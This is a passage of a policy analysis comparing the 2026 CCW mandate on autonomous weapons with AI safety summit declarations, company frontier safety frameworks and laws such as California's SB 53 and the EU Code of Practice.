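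By Thursday evening the main clauses were in square brackets. On Friday afternoon a draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain. The treaty's supporters then weakened their proposal in stages, from a protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft of about two on Saturday morning, the experts would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone, although the Convention's full title includes the words "Prohibitions or Restrictions".

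The final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to do the work, according to Jurist, a legal news service. States will decide only afterwards whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Its wording belongs to a long series:

| Year of decision | What states asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" |
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" |
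| 2019 | Clarify, consider and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2021 wording, reproduced in United Nations (2022), already used "elaborate", so delegates in 2026 reused a verb that Russia had accepted before. The experts' task has changed more than the verb. It went from questions to measures, then to elements (the 2023 text is in United Nations (2025)), and now to writing a whole instrument.

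The choice of verb matters less than the headlines suggested. The General Assembly used "elaborate" in its mandate for the BBNJ Agreement and in the Russian-sponsored mandate for the cybercrime convention, and both led to treaties. But the first mandate called for a "legally binding instrument" and the second for a "convention". Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons lost more on Friday night, when they gave up the word "protocol", than they did at half past three.

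### How the parties read the result

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and his foreign ministry defended the outcome. The ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). According to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Thöni expects the experts to settle which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows under regulation. If he is right, the experts will discuss prohibitions even though the mandate no longer mentions them.

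The Red Cross disagreed. It regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules (ICRC 2026). Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short.

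The United States had wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Both kept their veto over whatever the experts write. Løvold concludes that both got what they wanted. This is largely true of Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States gave up a little more. It had asked for five years and optional guidelines, but accepted two years with the legal status left open.

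The new mandate's value may depend on whether any states prepare to negotiate outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them belong to the CCW, they make up more than two thirds of its members, but they still cannot adopt a treaty there without consensus. They could take the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 despite arms exporters' objections. That treaty had a finished text and American support, both of which a treaty on autonomous weapons lacks. They could also write a treaty among themselves, as the opponents of cluster munitions did, and accept that the United States and Russia would stay out. Løvold thinks that serious governments will now have to go elsewhere. But the 2028 deadline gives the more cautious ones a reason to wait, as each review of the UN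 Forum on Forests did for supporters of a forest treaty.

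## AI safety declarations measured against the earlier cases

While the CCW's experts debated weapons, governments were holding summits on civilian AI. The early summits focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. No treaty was under negotiation, so the declarations, unlike the Forest Principles, did not replace a failed draft. Companies made many of the most specific promises. The technology also changes within months, so a promise about one generation of models may not fit the next. The earlier cases are an imperfect guide, but the three tests of wording, timing and sacrifice still apply.

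### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies, which could differ. They set no deadline and did not require anyone to test a model.

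At the Seoul summit of May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). They planned to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe, and stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China signed neither text.

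Sixteen companies went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined them later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and explain how the company had chosen them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It could change its approach if it explained its reasons in public.

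The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from safety. Its statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, mostly concerns access to AI, energy and jobs. The signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention thresholds for severe risk. China was among the 58 countries that signed, while The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security.

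A year later both countries endorsed a text with even less about safety. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) counts the United States, Britain and China among the 88 countries and organisations behind the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The full text, in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Its section on secure AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

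The UN General Assembly has set up a second series of meetings, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a scientific panel of 40 members to inform it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the meeting ended with a chair's text. The panel's leaders made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and the next AI summit takes place in Geneva that June (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)).

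### Safety institutes and a scientific report

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, building on a government task force from earlier that year. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. The institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, and leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to link them in an international network.

Both governments later renamed their institutes. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute, which concentrates on national security and crime and no longer works on bias. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The testing continued. Tanner and colleagues record that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from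 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024.

Companies were slow to allow such testing at first. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to give the British institute access to models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

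The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which may have influenced law more than the declaration did. At a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules for reporting AI incidents draw on the report. The participants spoke anonymously and the summary does not quote the laws, so these claims are worth checking but do not yet prove that the laws borrowed from the report's text.

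### The companies' promise to publish and, if necessary, to stop

The promise to publish a framework partly committed companies to something the leading ones had already done. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit opened. The commitments drew on all three (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), so the declaration took its wording from the companies.

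The timing is better evidence that Seoul influenced the others. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published frameworks in early February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived. They might eventually have written frameworks without a deadline, since customers and regulators were starting to ask for them, but probably not all in the same two weeks.

By December 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, includes six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency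 Preparedness in China*, 2025).

Several groups have judged the published frameworks, and their marks are low:

- The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies against the Seoul wording. It gave none of them more than a B− and six of them an F (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*).
- Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.
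- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds for biological and similar weapons. The company shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations. The Seoul text asked for an explanation, though it allowed companies to keep sensitive details private.

These scores depend on the graders' standards. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which also designed the ideal framework they used as a benchmark. They warn that a company may do more or less than its document promises. Their most useful comparison is between companies. A company that copied the best existing clause on every point would score 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

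*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of pledges, made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' trade association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. The members have larger safety teams, and the Forum has published guidance on such commitments, so their higher scores may have more to do with the type of company than with the pledges.

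Publishing a document requires little sacrifice. A promise to halt a model's release or development is a better test, because a company that halts falls behind its rivals. In December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting release and eight for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these conditions leave the decision to the company's leaders, in phrases such as "may consider".

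In February 2026 Anthropic removed the main commitment of this kind. Its earlier policy described safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and that the old rule gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public risk report every three to six months, but it now describes some of the more demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry.

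This may not have broken the Seoul commitment, which let companies change their approach if they gave reasons, as Anthropic did at length. But the promise to stop was the most demanding part of the Seoul text, and Anthropic dropped it after concluding that some of the next safeguards would be too expensive to adopt alone. The Pentagon did much the same in 2017, when it dropped its limit on unreliable cluster munitions a year before the limit was due to apply. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some observers now consider all such company commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are less harsh, because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused and point out that the policy already had an escape clause. The 2023 version of the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the October 2024 version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor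 reached the same threshold without equivalent ones.

Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their frameworks with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025 and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind deleted a numerical example of how much AI research would have to speed up to cross a threshold, and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

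### The ministers' promise of shared thresholds

The Seoul ministers' plan to propose thresholds for severe risk fails all three tests. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration included any thresholds, and no later international text used the ministers' wording. The summits' subject began to change within nine months, before any government had to apply a threshold to one of its own companies, so nobody gave anything up.

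The plan probably failed for political reasons. France wanted its summit to promote investment and access, and by February 2025 the new American administration opposed international rules on AI. The plan was also easy to abandon, because the ministers had stated only an ambition to make proposals "for consideration". The Forum on Forests had to take up the treaty question within five years, but the Seoul statement did not require ministers to account for unfinished work.

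### How the company frameworks entered the law

Three laws or codes now use company safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. The EU's AI Act requires companies to control systemic risks from the most capable models, and companies that sign its July 2025 Code of Practice can show compliance through a framework. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Williams and Freund call the company frameworks a foundation for all three.

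| Point | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company sets thresholds for "intolerable" risk | The company describes its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" | The company defines risk tiers that are "measurable" |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No general duty to stop | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
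| Changing the framework | Explain the reasons in public | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act |

The texts closely resemble each other, but they share earlier sources. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, already required a written safety protocol when its sponsor introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The legislature passed it that August, but the governor vetoed it. The EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their commitments in Seoul. Both laws could therefore have included frameworks without the summit, since lawmakers could have copied Anthropic's public policy directly. The Seoul commitments probably helped by spreading the practice to more companies, which made it harder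 for them to call a legal requirement unworkable.

The laws also share a weakness with the commitments, since the company writes most of the standard officials use to judge it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53. A company that faces a fine for breaking its own rules also has a reason to write "may" instead of "would". xAI made that change while the legislature was considering SB 53, though there is no evidence that the bill caused it. Anthropic has since published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing the document the law covers.

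### American rules with other origins

Some of the strongest government action on frontier AI in 2026 owed little to the summits. In June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to some new models before release. This resembles what four companies agreed to at Bletchley, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, and it gives the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted.

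That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department's export control powers predate the summit declarations and do not depend on them. The forced withdrawal was also a far greater restriction than any company had accepted in Seoul.

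CAISI's testing agreements are a closer case. They are voluntary, and the institute that first signed them dates from the week of the Bletchley summit. But President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety testing two days before the summit opened, so the institute would probably have existed without the summit.

### Five features compared

The earlier cases suggest five features that help a non-binding text have an effect. The summit declarations and the companies' commitments need separate columns because they differ on most of these features.

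| Feature | Summit declarations | Companies' commitments | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | No | Partly. There was a deadline, but each company sets its own thresholds | Later drafters copied the Brussels articles of 1874 and the arms trade draft of 2012. The Forest Principles gave them little to copy |
| Continuing forum | Yes, but each host can change the subject | Only an industry association | Annual climate conferences turned the Copenhagen pledges into the Paris system. The UN Forum on Forests met for years without producing a treaty |
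| Way round a veto | No body that could adopt a treaty by vote | Legislatures can regulate companies directly | The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote. The CCW cannot do this |
| Outside checking | Hardly any | Yes, but mostly of documents | Satellites could count missiles under SALT II, and emissions data exposed missed climate pledges. Nobody monitored the 2006 mine declaration |
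| Low cost to the leading powers | Yes | Low for publishing, high for stopping | The United States kept to SALT II while it was cheap. Britain relaxed its bombing limits when restraint became costly |

The wording of the AI declarations has become less specific over time, unlike that of the texts from the talks on autonomous weapons. The weapons talks began with eleven general principles and produced a rolling text that reads rather like a treaty. The AI summits began with a specific concern about catastrophic risk and a little over two years later produced a declaration on the benefits of AI. More of the leading powers signed in New Delhi than in Paris, but the New Delhi declaration contained less for them to agree to.

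States are also creating more forums. Besides the summits and the UN Dialogue, China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed its founding agreement. None is Western, according to participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe. The United States leads its own non-binding initiative on the supply of chips and minerals. Shaffer and Pollack expected rival texts like these where powerful states disagree. This rivalry makes any one declaration less likely to become the starting point for a treaty.

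The veto matters less for civilian AI than for weapons. No country can write rules for another country's army, but California can regulate companies based there, and the EU can regulate anyone who sells a model in Europe. Neither needed the US federal government or China to agree. Their laws do not cover a government's own use of AI or a developer that stays out of both markets, so they cannot fully replace a treaty.

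The companies' commitments do best on outside checking. Researchers can compare two versions of a framework line by line, which is how they noticed the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Checking whether a company followed its framework is much harder, because the test results and decisions are inside the company. In this respect the frameworks resemble the disputed clauses of SALT II more than its missile counts.

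### Preparation or substitute?

Those who think declarations prepare the way for binding rules can point to how soon SB 53 followed Seoul. It became law sixteen months later, whereas the Brussels articles took 25 years to reach a treaty and the bombing rules of 1923 took 54. Companies also tried out frameworks before legislators had to decide what to require. Supporters of this view can also cite Anthropic's retreat, because a company's refusal to stop alone is in effect an argument for holding all companies to the same rule. Williams and Freund draw this conclusion and think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

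Others fear that voluntary promises take the place of law. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would press for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves," it replied. This is close to the evidence needed to support the decoy theory, because the government used a voluntary text to answer a question about binding rules. But the reply came on the day of the announcement, when any press office would have defended the agreements, and one reply does not show that Britain agreed to the commitments in order to avoid a law.

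The laws partly support both sides. Like the Paris Agreement on climate change, SB 53 makes the procedure binding and leaves most of the content to the companies it covers. Without the frameworks, legislators might have written their own safety standards, as they tried to do with SB 1047. But the governor vetoed that bill, so a law built on company frameworks may have been the most that California could get.

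There was no treaty between governments for the declarations to displace. The consultations before the UN Dialogue suggest that many governments did not see safety as the most urgent subject. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other participants put safety first.
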